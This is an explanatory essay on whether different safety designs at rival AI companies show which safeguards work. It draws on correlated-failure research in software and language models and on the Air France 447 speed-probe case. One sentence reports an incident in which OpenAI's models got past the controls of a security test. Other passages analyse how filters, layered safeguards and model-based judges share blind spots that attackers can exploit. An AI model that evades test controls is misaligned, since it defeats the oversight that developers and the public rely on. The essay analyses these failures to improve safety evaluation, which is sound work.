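# Different safety approaches at rival AI developers and what the industry learns from them

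## What one company can learn from another company's design

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. They guard against largely the same dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that breaks into computer systems, but they use different methods. Do these differences show which methods work? Makers of aircraft, nuclear reactors, drugs and self-driving cars have faced the same question, most of them for much longer.

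A company's safety architecture is the set of design choices, safeguards, tests and rules it uses to keep its product from causing harm. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched one model in two forms. The public form, Fable, passes queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, while Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted, is available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Path to Astra* ties protection to tested ability, and reports that OpenAI's model Astra reached the company's own "Critical" level in cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes layers of protection that include the model's training, safeguards that act while it answers, and the policing of accounts after launch. Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers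 that make it run) lose control of any filter placed around it, so they have to build protection into the model itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data.

### Two views of variety

People who welcome this variety can start from how little anyone knows. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world. If every company settled on one method now, the industry would be staking everything on a guess, whereas several companies with several methods try several guesses at once. Variety may also contain the damage from a mistake. A trick that beats a filter at one company beats it everywhere if everyone uses the same filter. (Separately built systems can still fail together for a shared reason, so this protection needs evidence of its own.)

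Outsiders can also compare the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, put OpenAI first on risk assessment and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A public ranking like this may well embarrass a company into doing better. But Anthropic owed its lead partly to what the institute called "relatively strong transparency", along with its safety framework, research and governance. The grades are for conduct and disclosure, and a company that publishes everything could still run a filter that fails.

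Critics of variety argue that the companies' records cannot be compared. A company that designs its own safeguards tends to design its own tests of them too. Anthropic used its own scale to rate chemical and biological danger in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI sorts the same danger into "High" and "Critical". The two scales look roughly alike, but the two companies' testers might not place the same model at the same level.

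Lessons may also fail to spread between companies. When Anthropic improves the classifiers that decide which queries Fable passes down, a company with no such arrangement gains little. And a company can learn from a rival's failure only if it hears about it. Bengio and colleagues pointed to a lack of incident reporting, the absence of standardised outside audits, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about their safeguards.

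OpenAI partly supports this view. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability at frontier developers. It also drew a lesson for the whole industry from a recent incident in which its own models got past the controls of a security test. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing its own accident as an industry-wide problem, though the description may be right. The company has also promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

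Companies could report using a shared scale and still keep their separate designs. This would address most of the critics' complaint without requiring supporters of variety to give anything up, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The harder disagreement is over whether, even with a shared scale, the records of a handful of companies could ever show that one design is safer than another.

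### What a natural experiment needs

A natural experiment compares groups that received different treatments without a researcher assigning them. One of the most famous involved two rival water companies during London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Both supplied many of the same streets south of the Thames, but the Lambeth company had moved its intake upriver, away from the city's sewage, and the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. The physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers, compared with 37 per 10,000 among Lambeth's.

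Snow could compare designs that really differed, but AI developers' designs are often more alike than they first appear. OpenAI limited the released version of Astra to defensive work and is opening its more advanced cyber abilities to defenders in stages, according to a Japanese news report, ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). This is close to Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, and Google also has a trusted-access programme, Fairwind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes "defense in depth", meaning layers of safeguards arranged so that one can catch what another misses, and Google's approach fits that description too. A comparison of these companies may therefore show only how similar safeguards work when they are set differently.

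A confounder is something that differs along with the design and could itself explain the difference in outcomes. Snow's comparison had few confounders because the two companies' customers, rich and poor alike, lived side by side. The closest comparison in AI is between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under different safeguards, so the model cannot explain any difference in their outcomes. Differences between their users could, because anyone may use Fable, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. If Mythos turned out to cause fewer incidents, the vetting would explain that at least as well as the safeguards would.

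The outcomes also have to be comparable. Snow could count cholera deaths the same way whichever company supplied the water. AI developers have no common measure like this, though outside testers could supply part of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, while Anthropic cites testing of its 5.1 model by another evaluator, METR. Having one tester give the same test to every company's models would come closer to Snow's count.

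Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts events: miles driven, flights, patients, houses in Snow's cholera study, or sessions with a model. The session is the obvious unit for AI, but it is a poor measure of exposure to rare misuse, because a safeguard against weapon-making is tested only when somebody tries to make a weapon. A company that attracts more malicious users has more relevant exposure per million sessions. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. One can't tell from that figure alone how many sessions there were or how many involved a real attempt at harm.

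The last condition is that firms do not change their behaviour in response to one another. AI companies can read each other's announcements, and a user refused by a strict model can try a laxer one. A refusal that counts as a success for the strict company can therefore lead to an incident recorded as its rival's failure. Companies also change their designs for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A count of Fable 5 incidents over that summer would therefore combine results from two designs.

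This condition conflicts with the purpose of the exercise. When companies copy a better safeguard quickly, they protect their users sooner but also end the comparison sooner.

### How many accidents a comparison takes

Even a clean comparison is limited by how rare serious events are. If harm occurs at a true rate of r per use, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n uses without harm, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Three million uses without harm support the claim that harm occurs less than once in a million uses. Two companies with that same record have the same upper bound, but one could still be ten times as dangerous as the other.

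To tell two designs apart, harm has to happen. Suppose both have the same exposure and one is twice as dangerous. Each harmful event then has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the worse design, instead of the one-half it would have if the designs were equal. The task is to distinguish a coin that lands heads two times in three from a fair one. By the usual standards (a two-sided 5% test, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of events required is

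N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68.

Sixty-eight events from equally safe designs would split about 34 to 34, and chance alone would push the split past roughly 42 to 26 only one time in twenty. If one design is twice as dangerous, the expected split is about 45 to 23, which clears that line four times in five. When the safer design causes one event per million uses and the other causes two, the pair produces three events for every million uses of each. Sixty-eight events therefore take about 23 million uses of each design. The requirement depends heavily on how large the difference is:

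| How many times as dangerous the worse design is | Harmful events needed in total | Uses of each design, at one event per million for the safer one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 194 | about 78 million |
| 2 | about 68 | about 23 million |
| 3 | about 29 | about 7 million |
| 10 | about 9 | about 0.8 million |

In Snow's comparison of two water companies, cholera killed hundreds of people, and the death rate among one company's customers was more than eight times the rate among the other's. Most comparisons between competent engineers' designs will involve smaller differences and far fewer deaths.

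For a popular chatbot, 23 million uses is not much. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The other terms of the calculation are more difficult. Harm from a model's answer may happen months later and far away, where nobody connects it with the model. The formula also treats events as independent, but AI failures may well come in batches. If someone posts a working trick online and 68 people use it that afternoon, the investigator has learned about one flaw. The product also changes. The 5.1 system card is dated 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after the launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). How much of a clean record should carry over from one version to the next is a matter of judgement.

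Most importantly, the method requires 68 harmful events. That may be tolerable for bad advice about a tax form, but not for attacks with a biological weapon. For the gravest dangers, companies need a way to argue for safety that doesn't depend on counting disasters. One possibility is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

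Companies can instead count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These are useful because they are more common than harmful events. If a system has a hundred near misses for every harmful event, 68 near misses turn up after about 230,000 uses of each design, instead of the 23 million needed for 68 harmful events, and nobody has to be hurt. Engineers can also trace near misses back to a cause, which they can't do with a clean record.

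Comparing two designs by their near misses assumes that near misses turn into harm in the same proportion under both. A design with a good last line of defence turns would-be accidents into near misses, so a long list of them may be a sign of strength. Companies also find near misses only where they look, and the one that monitors most closely will tend to report the most. Counts of blocked requests, which an AI company's filter records automatically, can also mislead. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, a count of blocks would have fallen steeply although no user had become any less dangerous, because the company was removing false alarms. Somebody has to read the cases and decide which of them could have ended badly.

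### Three questions for every case

Whether the product is a reactor or a language model, the same three questions decide what a rival's record is worth:

1. Was the difference in design clean enough to compare, or did the firms also differ in their customers, their operating conditions or something else that could explain the result?
2. Did anyone measure outcomes on a common scale, over a known amount of use, and were there enough events or near misses to tell the designs apart?
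3. Did the lesson reach the firms that could use it, and did they change anything?

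## Programs and AI models built separately often fail together

Different safeguards at several AI companies protect people from one company's mistake only if the others haven't made the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. Software researchers looked for such failures in the 1980s by having many people separately write the same program, and others have recently run a similar test on language models. Both groups could give every system the same inputs and count failures the same way, so their comparisons are cleaner than any that rival companies produce by accident.

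### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams (N of them) separately write a program for the same job to guard against bugs. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand will fail together on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, suspected that it was too optimistic to assume separately written programs fail independently, because people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone. The question already mattered in practice. Swedish State Railways controlled points and signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs, turning the signals red when the two disagreed,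 and some aircraft already flew with dissimilar flight computers.

Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not remove common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They compared the 241 results that each program produced per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

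Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The difference is far too large to attribute to chance (z = 100.51). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

For example, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. Instead, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 did.

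Some programmers had made the same mistake. The program had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, the latter when that point lies between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

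Other programs failed together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found apparently unrelated errors that showed up on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Someone who looked only for identical bugs would therefore have underestimated how often the programs failed together.

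### The dispute over the experiment

Advocates of N-version programming objected to the result, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early proponent, and several of his former students. They argued that the programmers were students on a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

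In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. All the experiments, including UCLA's, had used students. One participant in Knight and Leveson's experiment had more than ten years of professional programming experience, yet that person's program failed on the same inputs as the program of a student who had none. The UCLA group's pair of identical faults came from a count of faults in the code, and the group had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

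The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a replication led by NASA. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to those the critics recommended, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics still had reason to question how well the numbers apply to other software. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggested that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with "or". The combined result is true if any one condition is true, so a program can get another condition wrong and still give the correct output. The mistake affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Programs with independent mistakes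 therefore fail together.

Voting did make the programs safer. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. According to Bishop, the average gain from a vote of three was only a factor of four in the NASA experiment and about 13 in a later flight-control experiment, where better-tested programs shared fewer faults. An engineer who knew only how reliable each program was could not have predicted any of these gains.

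### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs by people who never meet can fail together. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on input x. Now pick two versions at random. On that particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Users send many different inputs, however, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all of them:

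P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

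Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on one input in a thousand, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one in a million. But two programs have a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of both failing on a hard input, so they fail together on one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the independent rate. A majority vote of three such programs fails on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000, less than a fourfold improvement over a single program. The improvement in the NASA experiment was about the same size.

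More versions would help in this example because most programmers' programs handle even the hard inputs correctly. If most programmers' programs would fail on an input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and adding versions makes an error even more likely.

The model predicts shared failures even when the programmers have no contact. Keeping teams apart stops them from copying one another's errors but doesn't make the hard inputs easier. AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same research and train their AI systems on much of the same text. In the model's terms, they look more like several draws from one population than draws from different populations, and commercial rivalry doesn't remove the variation in difficulty between inputs.

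### What companies gain by differing on purpose

Draws from different populations behave better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the same algebra gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

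A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can be zero, or negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, if method A's hard 1% of inputs were entirely different from method B's, the two would never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs were also hard for B, the joint failure rate would still be 50 times the independent rate. It would fall to the independent rate only when the overlap shrank to one hard input in a hundred. Two methods can therefore differ a good deal and still fail together far more often than independence predicts. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have reduced the shared failures in their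 experiment by much.

Negative covariance occurs in practice. Bishop describes two faulty programs for protecting a nuclear reactor. On one output, the first program's errors were always a 1 where the answer was 0, and the second's were always a 0 where the answer was 1, so the two never got that output wrong on the same input.

For AI companies, using different safeguards matters less than using safeguards that fail on different requests. One company might put a filter around its model while another removes dangerous material from the training data. A disguised request could get past the filter, but it can't extract knowledge the second model never acquired. An attacker who pastes that knowledge into the prompt might get useful help from the second model, but would also give a filter more to catch. These two methods plausibly have different weak points, whereas two companies' filters trained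 on similar examples probably share weak points, even if neither company has seen the other's code.

To differ usefully, a company has to know where its rivals' safeguards fail. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by working out how their components could fail together and changing the design accordingly. An AI company can do this with its own layers of protection, but it can do so with a competitor's only if the competitor reports its failures. The poor incident reporting criticized in the *International AI Safety Report* therefore also makes it harder for companies to differ usefully.

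Different methods also don't help when everyone starts from the same wrong instructions. In the early experiments that Bishop reviewed, the specification was the main source of shared faults. When experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed the same reactor protection system, all the faults found by testing their versions against one another came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification. The closest thing AI companies have to a shared specification is the list of dangers they test for. If they have all left out the same danger, having different safeguards doesn't protect against it.

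Developing systems separately can also make mistakes harder to catch. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistaken requirements. AI companies face a similar choice. Sharing lessons probably makes them all safer on average, but it also makes them more alike, so when one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

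### The same test on language models

Several recent studies have tested language models instead of programmers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors, measured against human ratings, were also strongly correlated.

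Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often they gave the same wrong answer. With accuracy held fixed, pairs from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. By comparison, the average pair agreed 27 points more often than chance on the first leaderboard and 30 points more often on the second. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Outsiders who judge independence by company names could miss connections of this kind.

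More capable models seem to be more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for the fact that good models agree often simply because both are usually right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two benchmarks and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The questions' difficulty explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even among models with different developers and architectures.

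The simplest objection to these results is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same ones more often than random guessing predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed this by setting a separate baseline for each pair of models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, which gave 703 pairs. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer. On average, the pairs still failed together more often than this baseline predicted.

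Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to find out whether they could predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately. Texts with the same habits compress well together. They repeated the measurement on scrambled text to correct for letter frequencies. Pairs whose texts had less in common by this measure shared fewer failures on the benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but statistically distinguishable from zero on only four of them individually. The chance-corrected rate of shared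 failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different fifth.

This fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, since models that work differently fail together less often. But the correlation is modest, and even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing models for their differences would improve a group's performance.

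Other work from 2026 gives a sense of how little extra models can add. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. If n estimates all have correlation r with one another, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty estimates with this correlation are therefore worth about 1.65, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, and models from the same family were no more alike than others.

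In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other crowds. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

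Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes overruled models that were right. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this whenever more than half of the voters get a question wrong.

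Models sometimes make the same errors for reasons other than a shared gap in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the biggest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern shifted when Ali rotated the options and depended largely on one small model. There is also little evidence so far on whether models share confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident errors on hard science questions, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and was not statistically significant.

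### From wrong answers to safety failures

Nearly all of these studies score models on questions with a known answer, most of them multiple-choice. A safety failure is usually a harmful action, such as explaining how to make a weapon or breaking into a computer the model was told to leave alone. A model can answer every chemistry question correctly and still explain how to make a weapon, so two models with the same gaps in their knowledge may not have the same gaps in their safeguards. The studies also test models without the filters, monitoring and account checks that companies put around them. Those additions could make the complete systems less alike than the models inside them, or more alike if the companies all use similar ones, and these benchmarks can't show which.

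Deliberate misuse further complicates the comparison, because Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs that ordinary users send, while an attacker looks for the hard ones. In the worked example, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. An attacker who has found the hard 1% of inputs will defeat both on one attempt in a hundred, and can keep trying. The benchmark studies could exaggerate the danger, because safeguards may differ more than knowledge does, or understate it, because attackers choose their inputs.

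The same reasoning applies to layers of safeguards within one company. If each of two layers misses one attack in a hundred, together they will miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same attacks, they could together miss as many as one in a hundred. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is meant to strip dangerous knowledge out of a finished model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse, but later work found that the two have much the same effect. A company that used both might have fewer separate layers than it thought.

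Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, without access to the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model's answers 71% correct and those of a more capable Llama model only 67%. A developer that uses a rival's model as a checker may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

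Shared failures also limit what anyone can learn by comparing companies. Engineers who have several versions of a program often run them side by side and investigate wherever they disagree. This can work very well for finding mistakes that only some versions contain, and Bishop reports that it exposed 31 of 33 known faults in one reactor-protection project. But when every version is wrong in the same way, the comparison shows no disagreement. Knight and Leveson could count their 1,255 joint failures only because they had a 28th program that supplied the right answers, and AI companies have nothing like it. A weakness that all the companies share will not show up as a difference in their records. Developers who test one another's models will find it only if they decide for themselves what counts as a failure, without taking another company's result as the standard.

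## Aircraft: speed probes from two suppliers, and angle-of-attack failures at Airbus and Boeing

Companies can't discover a weakness they share by comparing their records, but the comparison should reveal a weakness in only one of two designs. Airbus's long-haul jets came close to an ideal test of this in the 2000s, when airlines flew the same aircraft, the A330 and A340, with speed probes from two makers, Thales and Goodrich. The records pointed to the worse probe, and regulators made airlines replace it, but only after 228 people had died.

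### The same aircraft with two makes of probe

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate the aircraft's speed. An A330 has three. In high cloud, ice crystals can collect in a probe faster than its heater melts them, and the measured pressure drops. In an example from France's air accident investigator, the BEA, this makes an A330 flying at 272 knots appear to be flying at 97. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

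The first A330s carried an early Goodrich speed probe. After several airlines reported wrong speed readings, the French regulator ordered airlines in 2001 to replace it with either a newer Goodrich probe or a Thales one, the C16195AA. This left two designs in service on the same aircraft type, which allowed an unplanned comparison.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with the Thales probes. The BEA concluded in its final report in 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked them. The autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed.

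Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and landed safely. The BEA's second interim report includes Airbus's list of 32 earlier events, from November 2003 to May 2009, in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes. Twenty-six involved the Thales model that flight 447 carried, two a newer Thales model (the C16195BA), and one the newer Goodrich probe. Airbus did not know the make in the other three.

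Rival companies rarely provide such a clean comparison. The aircraft, flight computers and cruising altitudes were the same whichever probe an airline used, so they can't explain why one make iced up more often. Differences between airlines might explain some of the gap, because an airline that flew through more tropical storms would meet more ice crystals with any probe.

A bigger problem is that the BEA's list gives no exposure: it counts events but not the flights made with each probe. One can still work out how lopsided the fleet would have to be for chance to explain the split. Of the 29 events with a known make, 28 involved Thales and one involved Goodrich. Suppose the two makes iced up equally often, and aircraft with Goodrich probes did a share s of the flying. The chance of at most one Goodrich event in 29 is then

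(1 − s)²⁹ + 29s(1 − s)²⁸

This probability falls below 5% once s exceeds about 15%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the split if Goodrich probes did a fifth of the flying. If they did only a thirtieth, we would expect about one event in 29 even if the probes were equally good.

The count also depended on how hard each airline searched. After the crash, Air France, which used Thales probes, went through its flight recordings and found six events from 2008 that it had missed. An airline with Goodrich probes might also have found more events if it had searched as hard.

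Regulators also had laboratory evidence. Flottau reported in *Aviation Week* in 2009 that, according to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Goodrich's probes had shown "greater reliability" in simulated extreme weather. The events in service suggested which probe was worse, and the tests made it much less likely that the difference came from the airlines' routes. An AI developer could make an even better comparison by putting two makers' filters around the same model and randomly assigning each user to one or the other.

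### What people knew before the crash

Air Caraïbes, a small French airline, had two icing events on its A330s in 2008 and decided to replace its Thales probes with the newer Thales model. It wrote to the French regulator, which forwarded the letter to EASA on 17 September and asked whether EASA would make the change compulsory.

A week later, Air France asked Airbus whether the newer Thales probe would solve the same problem. Airbus replied that it probably wouldn't, because Thales had developed it to deal with heavy rain. Airbus had recommended that probe in 2007 partly for its performance in severe icing, but dropped that claim from its bulletin in November 2008. Thales tested both models in February 2009 and found that the newer one did perform better in ice. In April, Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before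 the crash, and flight 447 still had the old ones.

These exchanges were all about replacing one Thales probe with another. But no event before March 2009 in the BEA's list is known to have involved the newer Goodrich probe, so the more useful comparison, between the two suppliers' probes, was already partly available.

EASA and Airbus reviewed the problem in December 2008. Airbus presented 17 cases, nine of them from that year, and could not explain the increase. It maintained that the aircraft were safe, and EASA left the replacement optional. On 30 March 2009, EASA told the French regulator that the events did not justify making the replacement compulsory. Five more events occurred in the last eleven days of May.

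A big reason for the delay was how Airbus classified the failure. It rated a sudden loss of several speed readings as "major", below the two most serious classes, because it assumed crews had trained for it and would follow the right procedure. Under rules EASA had approved, Airbus did not have to report failures in this class to the regulator. Flottau reported that EASA staff, in an internal presentation in late 2007, had described problems with the Thales probes as "at least hazardous". But the BEA found that EASA heard of no new case on the long-haul jets between November 2005 and September 2008, so the presentation may have concerned other Airbus models.

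After the crash, the BEA checked the assumption about crews against 13 of the earlier events. It found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not recognised the problem. Much of this evidence was already in the airlines' flight recordings before flight 447 took off, but Airbus and the regulators had used the earlier events only to learn about the probes, not how pilots responded. EASA's test pilots tried the failure again in a simulator after the accident and confirmed its rating as "major".

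The certification tests could not show which probe was better, because both makes had passed them. The official icing standard covered conditions only up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C, and dealt with supercooled water rather than ice crystals. All 13 flights the BEA studied were above about 34,000 feet, and in 12 the air was colder than −40°C. Airbus had added tougher tests, including some with ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet. A shared test is of little use for comparing designs if it leaves out the conditions in which they fail. AI companies could have the same problem if they agreed on a shared test for dangerous requests and attackers then used a kind of request it didn't include.

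### What the regulators ordered

In August 2009, EASA proposed that every A330 and A340 with Thales probes should have Goodrich ones in at least two of the three positions, the captain's and the standby. The first officer's could still be a Thales, but only the newer model. According to FlightGlobal, EASA reasoned that the newer Thales model had not yet proved as robust as Goodrich's against high-altitude ice crystals. The US Federal Aviation Administration's directive of 3 September, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A330–200 and –300 Series Airplanes* (2009), required the same replacements within 120 days. The agency allowed that long because Goodrich probes were in short supply.

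Regulators could order a change within months because a second supplier's probe was already approved. If every A330 had carried Thales probes, the crash would have exposed the same fault, but airlines would have had nothing better to install.

Later in September, EASA issued an emergency directive about loose connections on some of the replacement Goodrich probes, which could leak air and give false speeds (Australian Aviation, *EASA AD for A330 pitots*, 2009). EASA required airlines to check that the connections were tight. An aircraft that had kept one Thales probe had some protection, since its three probes no longer shared every fault. By February 2010, Air France had given up that protection by fitting Goodrich probes in all three positions, presumably because it cared more about having the better probe than about having different ones.

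### Different computers that rely on the same kind of sensor

Airbus deliberately builds variety into each aircraft. On an A330, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces. The aircraft has three primary flight computers and two secondary ones. The two kinds have different hardware and separately written software, so a bug in one kind won't necessarily stop the other. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777, but it built three different types of processor into each of that aircraft's primary flight computers.

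But different computers can't help much if they all receive the same wrong measurements. The A330's primary computers normally use the middle of the three measured speeds. When one speed strays too far from the other two, they reject it and average the other two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a simpler mode, called alternate law, in which the aircraft loses its automatic protection against stalling. They also switch to alternate law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second.

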